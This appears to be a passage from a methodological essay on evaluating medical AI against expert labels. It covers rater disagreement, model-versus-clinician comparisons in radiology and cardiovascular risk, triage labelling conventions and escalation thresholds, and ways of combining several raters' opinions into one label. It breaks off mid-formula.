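One argument models an expert as a biased coin. The correct answer for each case is defined as the majority label. Each further expert gives that label with probability p, the share of experts who chose it, and decides every case independently. The number of matches in N cases then follows the binomial distribution, with an expected accuracy of p. If p is 0.6, an expert has about a 1 in 60,000 chance of matching at least 80 labels out of 100. If p is 0.9, the chance is 99%. Guessing at random between two labels gives an expected accuracy of 50% in either case. On a test full of divisive cases, experts therefore score only a little higher than guessers,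 and a weak model will look close to expert level.

To check this on real images, Elangovan and colleagues used 500 chest X-rays from the CheXpert collection. Five radiologists had labelled each X-ray independently, and their majority vote was used as the correct answer. Three other radiologists were the human comparison. The results below are for one yes/no question, whether the X-ray shows a support device such as a tube or a pacemaker.

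| Votes of the five key radiologists | X-rays | Three other radiologists | Gemini 3 Preview | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2 | 50 | 67% | 62% | 60% |
| 4 to 1 | 105 | 90% | 77% | 76% |
| 5 to 0 | 345 | 98% | 72% | 72% |
| All | 500 | 93% | 72% | 72% |

On X-rays that split the radiologists who set the answer key 3 to 2, Gemini trailed the other radiologists by five points. It trailed them by 26 points on X-rays with a unanimous answer. The radiologists improved steadily as the cases became clearer but the models did not, which suggests that the models were missing things any radiologist can see.

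Elangovan and colleagues used F1 to measure how well Gemini and radiologists identified enlarged hearts. F1 combines the share of true cases a reader finds with the share of the reader's positive calls that are correct. Gemini scored 0.66 overall and the radiologists 0.68, but on the 162 unanimous X-rays, Gemini scored 0.35 and the radiologists 0.70. This is their most striking example of false parity. However, only 6 of those X-rays showed an enlarged heart, so a handful of readings could have produced the difference.

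They also analysed about 200,000 German screening mammograms, but the result is weaker evidence than such a large sample would normally provide. They had no independent radiologist for comparison, so they took the "human" answers from the same labels used to make the answer key. Wherever the first two radiologists agreed, this simulated human automatically scored 100%.

Elangovan and colleagues consider separate reporting critical when overall performance falls below 80%, a threshold they call a rule of thumb. To support it, they calculate a 2% chance of reaching 80% by guessing on 30 yes/no cases, but their own formula gives about 0.07%. A score above 80% can still be misleading. Only 9 of the 500 X-rays showed a collapsed lung, so a model that never reported one would be 98% accurate.

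It seems better to ignore the threshold and report results at each level of agreement, with the number of cases and positive cases, whenever the labels allow it. Often they don't, because a benchmark such as MedQA stores only one answer per question. Even five labels per case give only a rough estimate of agreement. If 80% of all radiologists would read an X-ray the same way, five chosen at random will still be unanimous about a third of the time.

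### Could the model replace one of the experts?

Another approach tests whether a model disagrees with experts more than the experts disagree with one another. Radiologists use such a test, called interchangeability, to decide whether one way of measuring can replace another. In *Equivalence of Anteroposterior and Frog-Leg Lateral Radiographs in Measuring Acetabular Index*, four specialists measured the slope of children's hip sockets on two X-ray views, then repeated the measurements at least four weeks later. The test takes the average squared difference between readings made by different methods and subtracts the average squared difference between readings made by the same method. The views counted as interchangeable if the upper end of the confidence interval for the square root of the result was below 3°.

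The same calculation works when the new method is software. Suppose two readers typically differ by 4°, and the software differs from a reader by 5°. The index is 5² − 4² = 9, and its square root is 3°, which is at the limit. *Can an artificial intelligence powered software reliably assess pelvic radiographs?* applied an index of this type to a program and three human readers. *Artificial intelligence fully automated analysis of handheld echocardiography in real‐world patients* did the same for ejection fraction, the share of blood the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat.

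Rater equivalence, also known as survey equivalence, expresses a model's score as the number of human raters needed to match it. Resnick and colleagues set aside one rater's labels for scoring, combine the labels of one or more other raters, and find the smallest panel that scores as well as the model. They calculated that a program for spotting personal attacks in Wikipedia comments was equivalent to 7.6 raters once they had calibrated its probabilities. The measure is simple, but it is easy to read too much into it. In the example of 100 yes/no cases, a panel of three experts who vote scores 81.9% against one further expert, and a panel of five scores 82.5%. The model that always gives the popular answer scores 84.5%, which no panel of any size reaches, so it is rated as equivalent to infinitely many voting experts.

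The alternative annotator test gives a yes-or-no verdict on whether a model can stand in for a human labeller. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, designed it for any labelling task. With doctors as the labellers, it runs as follows:

1. At least three doctors label the same random sample of cases. Between 50 and 100 cases are usually enough.
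2. The evaluator sets one doctor aside. In each case, the model's score is the share of the remaining doctors whose label it matches, and the excluded doctor receives a score in the same way.
3. The evaluator counts how often the model's score is at least as high as the excluded doctor's, and how often the doctor's is at least as high as the model's. Ties count for both.
4. A paired t-test checks whether the model's rate is higher than the doctor's rate minus an allowance, ε, for the model's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 when the labellers are experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for online crowd workers.
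5. The evaluator repeats steps 2 to 4 for every doctor and corrects for having run several tests.
6. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the doctors.

Suppose two doctors and the model classify a patient as urgent, but a third doctor does not. With the third doctor set aside, the model matches both of the others and the third doctor matches neither, so the model scores higher on that case. With either of the first two set aside instead, that doctor and the model each match one of the remaining two, so they tie.

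The size of the allowance, ε, matters a great deal. Suppose the model does at least as well as a certain doctor in 80 of 100 cases, and the doctor does at least as well as the model in 85. The model wins against that doctor with an ε of 0.2 but not with an ε of 0.1. In Calderon and colleagues' experiments, nearly every model passed nearly every task when ε was above 0.3, and nearly every model failed when it was below 0.05. A larger allowance for experts makes sense if the aim is to save money on labels. It is harder to defend in medicine, where experts are expensive because mistakes are serious, and Calderon and colleagues do say that the choice should depend partly on how serious errors are.

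The test also assumes that the doctors' collective opinion is the best available standard. Calderon and colleagues prove that a model that always gives the doctors' majority answer does at least as well as every one of them in every case, even if the majority is wrong. Poorly qualified doctors make the test easier to pass, so evaluators need to report who the doctors were and how well they agreed. A model can also pass on average but fail on one part of the job. On images of skin lesions, models from 2024 such as GPT-4o passed when labelling colours but did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders.

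A further assumption is that the same people label all the cases, which is rarely true when busy clinicians each label a few. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026) removed this assumption. Its version repeatedly draws a few human labels for each case, replaces one with the model's label, and checks how much agreement falls. By default, a model passes if disagreement rises by no more than about 10%. Across 20 datasets, most of them not medical, models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairings, and in 95 when each used its best prompt.

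Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where agreement among the humans is at least 0.2 on a scale like kappa's, because below that the humans have little shared opinion for a model to preserve. The physicians who rated answers in the NYU comparison of clinical chatbots had an alpha of 0.10 to 0.20. By this standard, their scores on the four-point scale couldn't show whether a model might replace one of them.

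### Eleven models and eight clinicians on heart risk

*Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification* (Ferreira Santos, de Brito Duarte and colleagues, May 2026) shows how much the phrase "as good as the average clinician" can conceal. The team wrote 30 short notes about imaginary outpatients. The task was to place each patient in one of three risk categories from European guidelines: low-to-moderate, high or very high. For 20 of the patients, the category depends on SCORE2, a formula that estimates the ten-year risk of a first cardiovascular event from age, sex, smoking, blood pressure and cholesterol. The other ten had conditions such as diabetes or existing artery disease, for which the guidelines assign a category directly.

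Three senior cardiologists wrote the answer key. They disagreed at first on 3 of the 30 patients and settled those by discussion. Eight other physicians then classified the same patients. Ferreira Santos and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises an error of two categories four times as heavily as an error of one. The physicians' individual kappas ranged from 0.15 to 0.93. Pooling all 240 of their ratings gave a kappa of 0.52, which became the benchmark for the average clinician.

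The eleven models' kappas ranged from 0.40 for GPT-5 Nano to 0.69 for GPT-4o. According to the article, five models equalled or exceeded the clinicians' 0.52, but its results table shows eight that did. Thirty patients are too few for a firm ranking. The 95% confidence interval was 0.44 to 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.28 to 0.67 for the pooled clinicians, so the study does not establish that even the best model was better than the clinicians.

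It gives some reason to think that the better models agreed with this committee about as well as a physician picked at random from these eight. But the physicians differ so much that the average describes hardly any of them. Replacing the one who scored 0.15 with GPT-4o would have brought the classifications much closer to the guidelines, while replacing the one who scored 0.93 would have moved them much further away.

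Equal kappas can also come from different mistakes. None of the eight physicians confused low-to-moderate risk with very high risk. Six of the eleven models did, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose kappa of 0.61 was above the clinicians' benchmark. Ten of the models underestimated risk more often than they overestimated it, which could leave patients without preventive treatment. In four of its 60 answers, GPT-5 declined to classify the patient because the notes didn't include smoking status, a sensible reason since smoking is one of the formula's inputs. Those answers count as wrong in the accuracy figures but are excluded from the kappa.

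For the 20 patients who needed SCORE2, heart risk is mostly a matter of calculation, despite the wide spread among the physicians, because the guidelines specify a formula and the cut-offs for each age group. Ferreira Santos and colleagues entered the risk factors that each model had extracted from those patients' notes into a spreadsheet containing the formula. Agreement with the committee rose to a kappa of between 0.85 and 0.90 for every model. GPT-5 Nano had reached only 0.15 by itself, and GPT-4o, which had scored highest, rose from 0.61 to 0.90. The models had read the notes correctly and then got the arithmetic or the cut-offs wrong. Nobody ran the same check on the physicians, so their low average may also reflect miscalculation.

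## Conventions that make one answer correct

The cardiologists who wrote the answer key for the heart-risk study could settle their disagreements because European guidelines specify a formula and cut-offs. Benchmark makers can create the same situation by stating what a clinician would otherwise have to assume: where the patient is, what treatment is available there, which edition of which guideline applies, and at what moment to assess the patient. For cases that still fit two categories, they can add a written priority rule for which one to assign.

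A death certificate may list several conditions, but by long-standing convention the main tables of death statistics count one cause per person. The World Health Organization (WHO) calls it the underlying cause. In WHO's definition, quoted by New Zealand's health agency, Te Whatu Ora, it is the illness or injury that "initiated the train of morbid events" leading to death. For accidents and violence, it is the event that inflicted the fatal injury. If a woman falls, breaks her hip and dies of pneumonia as a result, the underlying cause is the fall.

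Coders follow a fixed procedure to reach that answer. WHO's *ICD-11 Reference Guide* has eight numbered steps for finding the starting point of the sequence, followed by instructions for modifying the result. Software can now do the selection, and DHIS2's *ICD-11 Cause of Death Mortality App* uses a WHO program for it. The procedure is meant to make countries' figures comparable. A doctor who says that pneumonia killed the woman isn't mistaken, because the statisticians are counting something else. The rules also depend on a standard certificate. According to WHO's *Cause of death*, the certificate went more than 50 years without an update before 2016, longer than most clinical guidelines last.

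### Guideline versions and time points

MedCalc-Bench is a widely used test of medical calculation. Each question gives a published case report and asks for one of 55 scores or measurements. To make the labels, GPT-4 extracted the relevant facts from each report and a script did the arithmetic. A model's number counts as correct if it is within 5% of the label.

In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) checked the 1,047 test cases. Five runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search and code execution, recomputed each answer without seeing the original label, or replied that the report lacked the necessary information. The runs agreed closely enough to produce a new label for 887 cases. The new number differed from the old one by more than 5% in 220 of these, and the new label for another 66 was that no answer was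 possible. These 286 cases are 27% of the test set.

Some of the old labels were wrong. In one case GPT-4 had apparently mistaken a haemoglobin value for albumin, and one script double-counted part of the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness. But when three physicians recomputed 50 of the disputed cases, their comments showed that many of the questions had more than one defensible answer.

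One reason was that the questions rarely specified a time point. A case report may cover weeks or months, and the patient's score can change from day to day. CURB-65, for example, rates the severity of pneumonia. A 70-year-old who arrives confused and taking 32 breaths a minute gets one point each for age, confusion and fast breathing. Three days later, the same patient is clear-headed and breathing normally, and gets only the point for age. Both scores are correct, but only one can match an answer key that lists a single number.

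Another reason was that the rules change. Doctors multiply an opioid dose by a conversion factor to get the equivalent dose of morphine, and for methadone they long used a factor that rose with the dose. NYSCHP, a New York pharmacists' organisation, lists factors of 4, 8, 10 and 12. *CDC Clinical Practice Guideline for Prescribing Opioids for Pain* (Dowell, Ragan and colleagues, 2022) replaced the 2016 opioid guideline from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The conversion table that CDC uses with it has a single factor of 4.7 for methadone.

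| Methadone per day | Morphine equivalent, older factors | Morphine equivalent, factor of 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mg | 40 mg | 47 mg |
| 50 mg | 500 mg | 235 mg |
| 70 mg | 840 mg | 329 mg |

The two results differ by more than 5% at every one of these doses. Ye and colleagues add that guidance in some states, such as Maryland and Utah, still reflects the older schedule. Naming the guideline and its year in the question would leave one right answer.

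The physicians' answers matched the new label in 37 of the 50 cases and the old label in 10. This is good evidence that the new labels are better, but not that 27% of the old ones were wrong. Ye and colleagues picked cases with especially large disagreements, and only one physician worked on each. If the old label were right in 20% of all 286 flagged cases, as in this sample, the error rate would be about 22%. Even that figure would include cases where the physician's answer and the old label differed only because they were based on different dates or guidelines. However, the 160 cases in which the five runs did not produce an agreed answer may contain many more errors.

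Models' scores depended heavily on the choice of labels. In February 2026, four leading models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% against the old labels. Ye and colleagues estimate that these scores were 16 to 23 points too low. Gemini had produced most of the new labels, so part of the gain under those labels may come from tendencies that language models share.

A training experiment avoids some of that problem. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on the same 4,593 cases, one with the old labels and the other with the new ones, by rewarding answers that matched the label. Both started at 28% on the physicians' 50 cases. Late in training, the copy with the new labels averaged 51.9% and the other 38.4%, a gap of 13.5 points. The gap was largest on these cases because the old and new labels differed most there. On three other sets of medical questions, it was about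 one point. Still, an unstated assumption in an answer key can distort scores, and developers who train on the key also teach the assumption to their models.

### Saying where the patient is

The drugs, equipment and insurance available affect which treatment is right, as the comparisons of Watson for Oncology with Asian hospitals showed. Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, built a test for Kenyan primary care. In workshops and later submissions, 145 nurses in three counties wrote thousands of scenarios based on the patients they see. In mid-2025 the team gave 507 of these to five models: GPT-4.1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and MedGemma. They prompted each model to answer as a professor of primary healthcare in Kenya, give advice suited to a community nurse there, and use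 local guidelines where appropriate.

The prompt didn't specify a guideline or list the drugs and tests available, so it didn't determine a single correct answer. Six family physicians who practise in Kenya supplied the local knowledge instead. Working in pairs, they scored each answer from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities, including how well it took account of local culture and resources. o3 averaged 4.86 on that quality, and a comparison group of Kenyan doctors averaged 4.33. The models averaged between 4.25 and 4.72 on agreement with guidelines, and the comparison group averaged 2.86.

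When two raters differed by one point, the answer received the lower score, so ratings of 3 and 4 became 3 instead of 3.5. This convention would take more points from whichever group's answers the raters disagreed on more often. The raters often disagreed, with weighted kappa ranging from 0.07 to 0.55 for the doctors' answers and from −0.10 to 0.40 for the models', depending on the quality being rated.

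The doctors' low marks are hard to interpret. More than half of the doctors had less than a year's experience, which may explain some real mistakes. But their task was to advise a nurse whose basic competence they could assume, and their median answer was 100 words long, while the models' medians ranged from 377 to 1,015 words. Mwaniki and colleagues warn that the doctors' scores may partly reflect "appropriate, resource-aware decision-making". A doctor might leave out a blood test because many rural clinics can't do it, and a rater who had a better-equipped clinic in mind might then mark the answer down. Listing what the clinic has in stock would narrow the range of right answers much more than stating the country does.

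### Sorting patients' messages

Even with the setting fixed, a patient can fall between two categories. This often happens with messages people send to doctors online, which tend to be short and informal. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (Zhou and Li, May 2026) gives detailed rules for such messages. The messages in the study came from HealthCareMagic, an online consultation service, and each received one of four labels.

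| Label | When a clinician should respond | Typical reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Self-care | No response needed | Mild cold, general question, past illness |
| Schedule-visit | Within days or weeks | Persistent symptoms, change of medication |
| Urgent-clinician-review | Within 24–48 hours | Worsening symptoms, signs of infection |
| Emergency-referral | Immediately | Stroke-like symptoms, seizure, severe bleeding |

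Two researchers began with a pilot in which each labelled the same 50 messages separately. They looked for recurring disagreements and revised their guideline over six rounds. Many disagreements were about whether a message needed a visit at all, or whether a visit could wait. The researchers added rules for special groups such as infants, for questions about laboratory results, and for separating people with active symptoms from those who only wanted information. They also put the rules in an explicit order of priority.

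One added principle, "triage from text alone", requires labellers to use only what the message contains and not try to diagnose the sender. If an important fact is missing, they still choose the safest reasonable level and also set an insufficient-information flag. The flag records the doubt but is not a fifth category, so a model can't earn credit by declining to choose.

One of the messages in the study's appendix is from a person who feels tightness in the chest and becomes breathless when lying down. Sitting up helps, but the previous night it took several hours before the person could go back to bed. The person has had three heart attacks. Applied in turn, the rules give the following result:

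1. "Triage from text alone." A doctor might suspect heart failure, but the labeller may not assume it. The message gives no pulse or blood pressure, which is a reason to set the flag.
2. The symptoms are active, so the labeller uses the rules on severity, not those for general questions.
3. "Label by the most severe signal." Here that is chest tightness with breathlessness. Chest pain of unclear severity goes to urgent review "unless red flags suggest emergency", and acute shortness of breath is on the list of emergencies.
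4. Vulnerable patients have a lower threshold for escalation. Three heart attacks would presumably qualify.
5. "Prefer higher acuity when adjacent labels are ambiguous." If the message falls between urgent review and emergency, it becomes an emergency.

The label in the study is urgent review. One could defend it by arguing that breathlessness that goes away on sitting up may not count as acute. But that defence depends on one person's reading of "acute", and the rules were meant to make such readings unnecessary. The case was also supposed to be easy, since the researchers had checked it as a clear example, and Zhou and Li included it in prompts to show models how to apply the labels.

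Claude Sonnet 4.5 first labeled every message using the finished guideline. The two researchers then independently reviewed the labels for the 300 messages in the test set and discussed those they disagreed on or were unsure about. They changed 114 labels, or 38%. The article describes the reviewers as researchers and lists as a limitation that the labels were "not clinician adjudicated". Each message originally came with a doctor's reply, but Zhou and Li used the replies only to help find likely emergencies.

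The kappa between the model's first labels and the final labels was 0.35. This figure needs some caution because the article also reports a kappa of 0.86 with 85% agreement for another 40 messages, chosen because they were clear, and an ordinary kappa cannot exceed the raw agreement. Zhou and Li may have used a weighted version. Either way, the 0.35 compares a model with people. The two researchers' separate labels no longer exist in a usable form, so nobody can calculate how well they agreed with each other or whether six rounds of revision had helped.

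Urgent review was the least reliable category. Zhou and Li tested six models, most of them small. The best, Claude Haiku 4.5 with twelve worked examples in its prompt, had an average F1 score of 0.475 across the four categories but only 0.34 for urgent review. When both models in a pair chose self-care, their answer matched the key 91–98% of the time, compared with only 24–27% when both chose urgent review.

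The models were given the main rules, including the instruction to choose the higher level when uncertain. They seem to have applied that instruction more freely than the researchers did, since each pair of models agreed on urgent review for 57 to 66 messages, while the answer key has only 37. The guideline limits the instruction to "genuinely ambiguous" cases, which can mean anything from an even chance of needing urgent care to a small one.

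### How much doubt justifies escalation

A threshold can be derived from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that a patient needs the more urgent category. C_over is the cost of over-triage, or sending someone to more urgent care than necessary, and C_under is the cost of under-triage. Escalating is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_over. Not escalating has an expected cost of p × C_under. Escalation is therefore the cheaper choice when:

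(1 − p) × C_over < p × C_under

which rearranges to:

p > C_over / (C_over + C_under)

If under-triage is nine times as harmful as over-triage, the threshold for escalating a patient is a 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%, chance of needing urgent care. Suppose 100 patients each have a 15% chance. Escalating all of them produces about 85 unnecessary referrals, or 85 units of harm. Escalating none misses about 15 urgent cases at nine units each, or 135 units. If the chance were 5%, escalating all would produce about 95 units of harm and escalating none about 45, so it would be better to wait.

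When the two mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 50% and the best choice is the more likely category. If under-triage is the worse mistake, the rule "choose the more urgent level" is easy to justify for a patient with about an even chance of needing that level. For a patient with a 15% chance, the answer depends on how much worse under-triage is, which differs between places. In an overcrowded emergency department, an unnecessary referral delays other patients' care. If crowding tripled the harm from over-triage, the threshold would rise from 10% to 25%, and all 100 patients in the example would get a different label even though their condition was unchanged.

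The rule also changes what a label means. With the 10% threshold, all 100 patients are labelled urgent, although about 85 of them don't need urgent care. A model that called everyone urgent would score 100% on these patients, while one that always named the likelier category would score zero, however accurately it estimated their risks. This kind of answer key tests whether a model makes the right decision given how harmful each kind of error is considered to be, so the model needs that information.

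The scoring should reflect these conventions too. Zhou and Li's main measure, F1 averaged over categories, doesn't account for whether a mistake was in the dangerous direction. GPT-4o-mini had the lowest under-triage rate of any system they tested, at 5.3%, but ranked below three other language models on F1. Zhou and Li therefore report under-triage separately and say that a clinic worried mainly about missed emergencies might prefer the model with the lower F1.

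### Symptoms the patient doesn't mention

Nurses who give advice by telephone often work from commercial sets of written protocols. *ALLMTS* (Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues, October 2026) describes a system that uses one such set of 314 guidelines for adults. A language model reads the nurse's note of the call and selects a guideline. When two apply, it chooses the one for the more specific part of the body, but a life-threatening condition takes precedence. The model then answers the guideline's yes-or-no questions, which run from the most urgent level of care to the least. The first "yes" in that order determines the level, so nobody has to weigh a serious symptom against a reassuring one.

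The system treats any symptom missing from the note as absent. That is reasonable if a nurse has already asked about the danger signs, but much less so if a patient has typed one sentence. Zhou and Li's labellers instead choose the safest reasonable level. *CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, August 2026), a benchmark of conversations with patients, has a separate label for missing information, and the correct action in such cases is to ask for it.

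Hua and colleagues give the example of a user who writes only "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" The three sets of rules treat this message differently.

| Rules | Treatment of missing facts | Likely result for the dizzy user |
|---|---|---|
| Hua and colleagues | Ask before recommending care | Questions about other symptoms |
| Zhou and Li | Choose the safest reasonable level and set a flag | A scheduled visit, the usual label for dizziness without red flags |
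| Janiszewski and colleagues | Treat unmentioned symptoms as absent | A level based on dizziness alone |

Each rule suits its purpose, because a chatbot can ask a question and wait for the reply, whereas a clinic sorting a queue of messages has to assign each one to a category. But a model that gives the dizzy user the same response every time will match at most one of these answer keys.

CARE-Bench is unusually open about where its labels come from. GPT-5.5 rewrote real and simulated consultations, along with patient messages, as 500 cases in which the patient reveals information in up to three stages. A doctoral student in public health checked the cases the process flagged, and a medical trainee reviewed those that needed clinical judgment. Hua and colleagues then sorted all 1,059 labels by origin.

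| Origin of the label | Labels | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The original clinician's direct recommendation | 374 | 35.3% |
| A condition the clinician had set, such as seeking care if a symptom appears | 246 | 23.2% |
| The benchmark's reasoning about missing information | 345 | 32.6% |
| The reviewers' decision where the source was ambiguous | 94 | 8.9% |

Hua and colleagues say that these classes "do not establish clinical ground truth", but they are still useful because a wrong answer means something different in each class. When a model departs from a direct recommendation, its answer conflicts with the advice of a clinician who answered the patient. If it recommends a visit before asking questions, the answer may conflict only with the benchmark's rule about the order of steps. Scoring each class separately would show which kind of disagreement was more common.

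### When the model has to guess the rule

Janiszewski and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on 566 invented telephone calls, giving it varying amounts of help. Their experiments give some idea of how many points a model can lose by not knowing the rules.

| Help given to GPT-5.2 | Matched the key | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|
| Names and definitions of the care levels | 47% | 44% |
| The same, with web search | 50% | 39% |
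| Full text of the guideline selected for the call | 90% | 4% |
| The ALLMTS system, which answers the guideline's questions one by one | 95% | 2% |

Giving the model the text of a guideline raised its score by 43 points. Its general medical knowledge was the same before and after, so most of its errors without the text came from not knowing these protocols' thresholds. When the team ran 50 of the calls ten times, using five broader levels of urgency, the model without the guideline got the same 12 wrong every time. Most of its errors were over-triage, as expected from a model with a lower threshold for escalation than the protocols have. These errors could still cause harm, because a telephone service that sent 44% of callers to more urgent care than they needed would soon fill the local emergency departments.

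The 95% comes from calls written by the protocols' publisher, each designed to test a single question in a single guideline. Janiszewski and colleagues acknowledge that this is circular. On two sets of vignettes from other researchers, their system scored only 41% and 58%. Clinical experts thought these vignettes left out details the protocols require, and more than half of the errors on the first set were failures to reach any answer. Unfamiliar conventions and missing information therefore both contributed to the drop, but the results don't show how much each contributed.

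Written protocols seem to make people consistent. Five expert telephone nurses chose the level of care in the answer key 94.4% of the time on the same 50 calls. Some of that agreement arose because two nurse editors had already revised or discarded calls on which they disagreed. Agreement was still far higher than on most of the clinical judgments described earlier.

CARE-Bench deliberately leaves models to guess the triage rules, since ordinary users don't explain them to a chatbot. Hua and colleagues tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. When the answer key called for asking for more information, only 19.0% of replies did so. The figure rose to 33.5% when a short prompt told the models to be brief and to ask questions if they needed more information to choose an action. The most common mistake was to recommend a non-urgent appointment.

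Part of that failure rate comes from a scoring rule that counts a reply as a recommendation if it both asks a question and recommends seeing a doctor. Many clinicians would accept a reply like "book an appointment this week, and tell me whether you have had a fever". Hua and colleagues have a good reason for the rule, since a sick person may not be able to pick out the next step from a long reply with several kinds of advice. But a reply with one sensible question and a cautious suggestion gets the same score as a reply that asked nothing.

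Evaluators can avoid this problem by giving the model the labellers' rules, as Zhou and Li largely did. They can do better still by testing it with and without the rules, as Janiszewski and colleagues did. The score with the rules measures how well the model applies them, and the difference between the two scores measures how far its default answers depart from the convention.

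## Turning several opinions into one label

Labellers who follow written rules still disagree on some cases, so a benchmark that stores one answer per case needs a way to combine their opinions. Developers can take a vote, hold a discussion, ask a senior colleague to decide, run several rounds of anonymous rating, or fit a statistical model of each rater's mistakes. The number of labellers varies even within one speciality. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* covers 167 datasets used to test eye-imaging software. One person labelled the images in 17% of them, two people in 26%, and three or more in 25%. The number was not reported for the rest.

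### Majority vote

In a majority vote, each rater labels the case separately and the most common label wins. Voting works because independent mistakes tend to cancel out. If three raters are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority is right in 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of cases. If all three learned the same wrong habit and err on the same cases, the majority is right only 80% of the time. On a hard case that only 40% of doctors would get right, a majority of three independent raters is right 35% of the time and a majority of five 32%, so adding voters makes the label less likely to be right.

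Votes can also tie, as when two raters disagree or three raters choose three different categories. The rule for breaking ties may have nothing to do with medicine. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026), which combines labels from eleven language models, breaks ties in alphabetical order. In a triage benchmark, that rule would turn a tie between "routine" and "urgent" into "routine". If the developers had named the more serious category "emergency" instead, the label would be "emergency".

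### A senior reviewer

Adjudication gives disputed cases a second look, often by someone more senior. In *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, a 2026 study from Liberia, two optometrists graded photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes, and a senior retina specialist decided the cases they disagreed on. This saves the specialist time, but the specialist never sees cases where both optometrists made the same mistake. If each optometrist misses 20% of diseased eyes and their misses are independent, 4% of diseased eyes will be missed by both. That share could be as high as 20% if they overlook the same faint signs.

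The final label can also depend heavily on one person. In *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System*, the labels after arbitration agreed more closely with the second grader's (kappa 0.84) than with the first grader's (kappa 0.66). The second grader may have been more accurate, but the same difference could appear if an arbitrator saw the earlier grades and deferred to the more experienced colleague.

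A more serious problem arises when the output of the model under test affects which cases are reviewed. The scoping review found that some developers with a single grader adjudicated only the images on which the grader and the software disagreed. Suppose the two agree on 85 of 100 images and are both wrong on 5 of those. A specialist reviews the other 15 and agrees with the software on 8. The software's true accuracy is 80 + 8 = 88%, but its measured accuracy is 93% because the five shared mistakes count as correct. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* calls this method discrepancy analysis and reports that it is typically not recommended because it gives biased estimates. A 2019 study of a national screening programme, *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, had a similar weakness. It used the grade on which the algorithm and the regional grader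 agreed as the reference label for images that had not been adjudicated.

### Discussion until everyone agrees

Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, compared voting with discussion. Three retina specialists separately graded 1,813 photographs for diabetic retinopathy on a five-level scale, from no disease to the most advanced form. They then reviewed every image they had graded differently, partly in live sessions, until all three agreed.

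The discussion changed the majority's label on 113 images, 97 of them to a more serious grade. In the end, the specialists graded 210 images as moderate or worse. Their majority vote had caught 185 of these, or 88.1%, while individual specialists had caught between 74% and 82%.

Some of the changes corrected slips, which one doctor can settle by pointing to the spot on the image. Three general ophthalmologists had also graded the images, and their majority grade differed from the specialists' consensus on 193 of them. In 36% of those cases, the general ophthalmologists had missed microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels. In another 20%, the two groups disagreed about whether a mark was disease or an artefact, such as dust on the lens.

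Other disagreements were about where one grade ends and the next begins. The specialists resolved these by agreeing on definitions more precise than those in the published scale, and said they had been more exact than doctors usually are in everyday practice. Their definitions were in effect a new convention, and three other specialists might have agreed unanimously on different boundaries.

The 88.1% shows only how often the same three people kept their earlier answer after talking, not how accurate a majority vote is. Nobody checked the disputed images against an independent test. Still, the choice of answer key affected how much the developers' model appeared to improve. They measured their models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one. For moderate or worse disease, their old model scored 0.952 against the vote and 0.942 against the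 consensus, while the new one scored 0.986 against both.

Discussion can help because one person may know something the others don't, and a vote counts only their labels. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), experts adjudicated possible errors in medical text, and in 12% of their judgments they said they needed more research before deciding. After reading comments from annotators and an LLM judge, they recorded errors in some of those passages and in others where they had at first seen none.

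In a live meeting, a confident professor may persuade two junior colleagues without offering a better reason. The consensus label doesn't show whether they recognised a haemorrhage they had missed or just gave in. Developers can check for this by keeping the labels each person gave before the discussion and counting how often each person's view prevailed. If the professor wins nine disputes in ten, the panel adds little to the professor's own opinion.

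### Delphi rounds

The Delphi method lets experts exchange reasons without meeting. A facilitator sends the cases to a panel, whose members rate them privately and explain their ratings. The facilitator then sends everyone a summary of the ratings and the anonymous reasons, and the members rate the cases again. The rounds end when agreement reaches a threshold set in advance, or when opinions stop changing. The process produces a label for each case that reaches the threshold and a list of the cases that don't.

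Suppose six of ten doctors call a patient urgent in the first round, and eight must agree for the case to pass. In the second round, two of the other four change their minds and the case passes. They may have read a colleague's comment about a drug interaction they had overlooked, or they may have noticed that they were outnumbered. Anonymity hides who holds the majority view but not how many people hold it. Agreement can also rise because dissenters get tired and stop replying. If two of the four drop out, agreement rises from 60% to 75% (six of eight), although nobody has changed their mind.

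A higher threshold leaves more cases without a label, and the developers must decide what to do with them. The facilitator also has some influence, since summarising the majority's reasons in detail and the minority's in one line will move people towards the majority.

### The Dawid-Skene model

Voting counts every rater equally, but raters differ in how often they are wrong and in which direction. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each rater's error rates without knowing the right answers. They first applied the method to anaesthetists who had used a four-point scale to rate the health of 45 patients before surgery.

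Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, set out the model in two parts. The class prior, π, gives the share of cases that truly belong to each class. Each rater j also has an error table, θⱼ, with a row for each true class and a column for each label. The entry θⱼ(k, l) is the probability that rater j gives label l to a case whose true class is k. If rater j gives a case the label yⱼ, the probability that its true class is k is:

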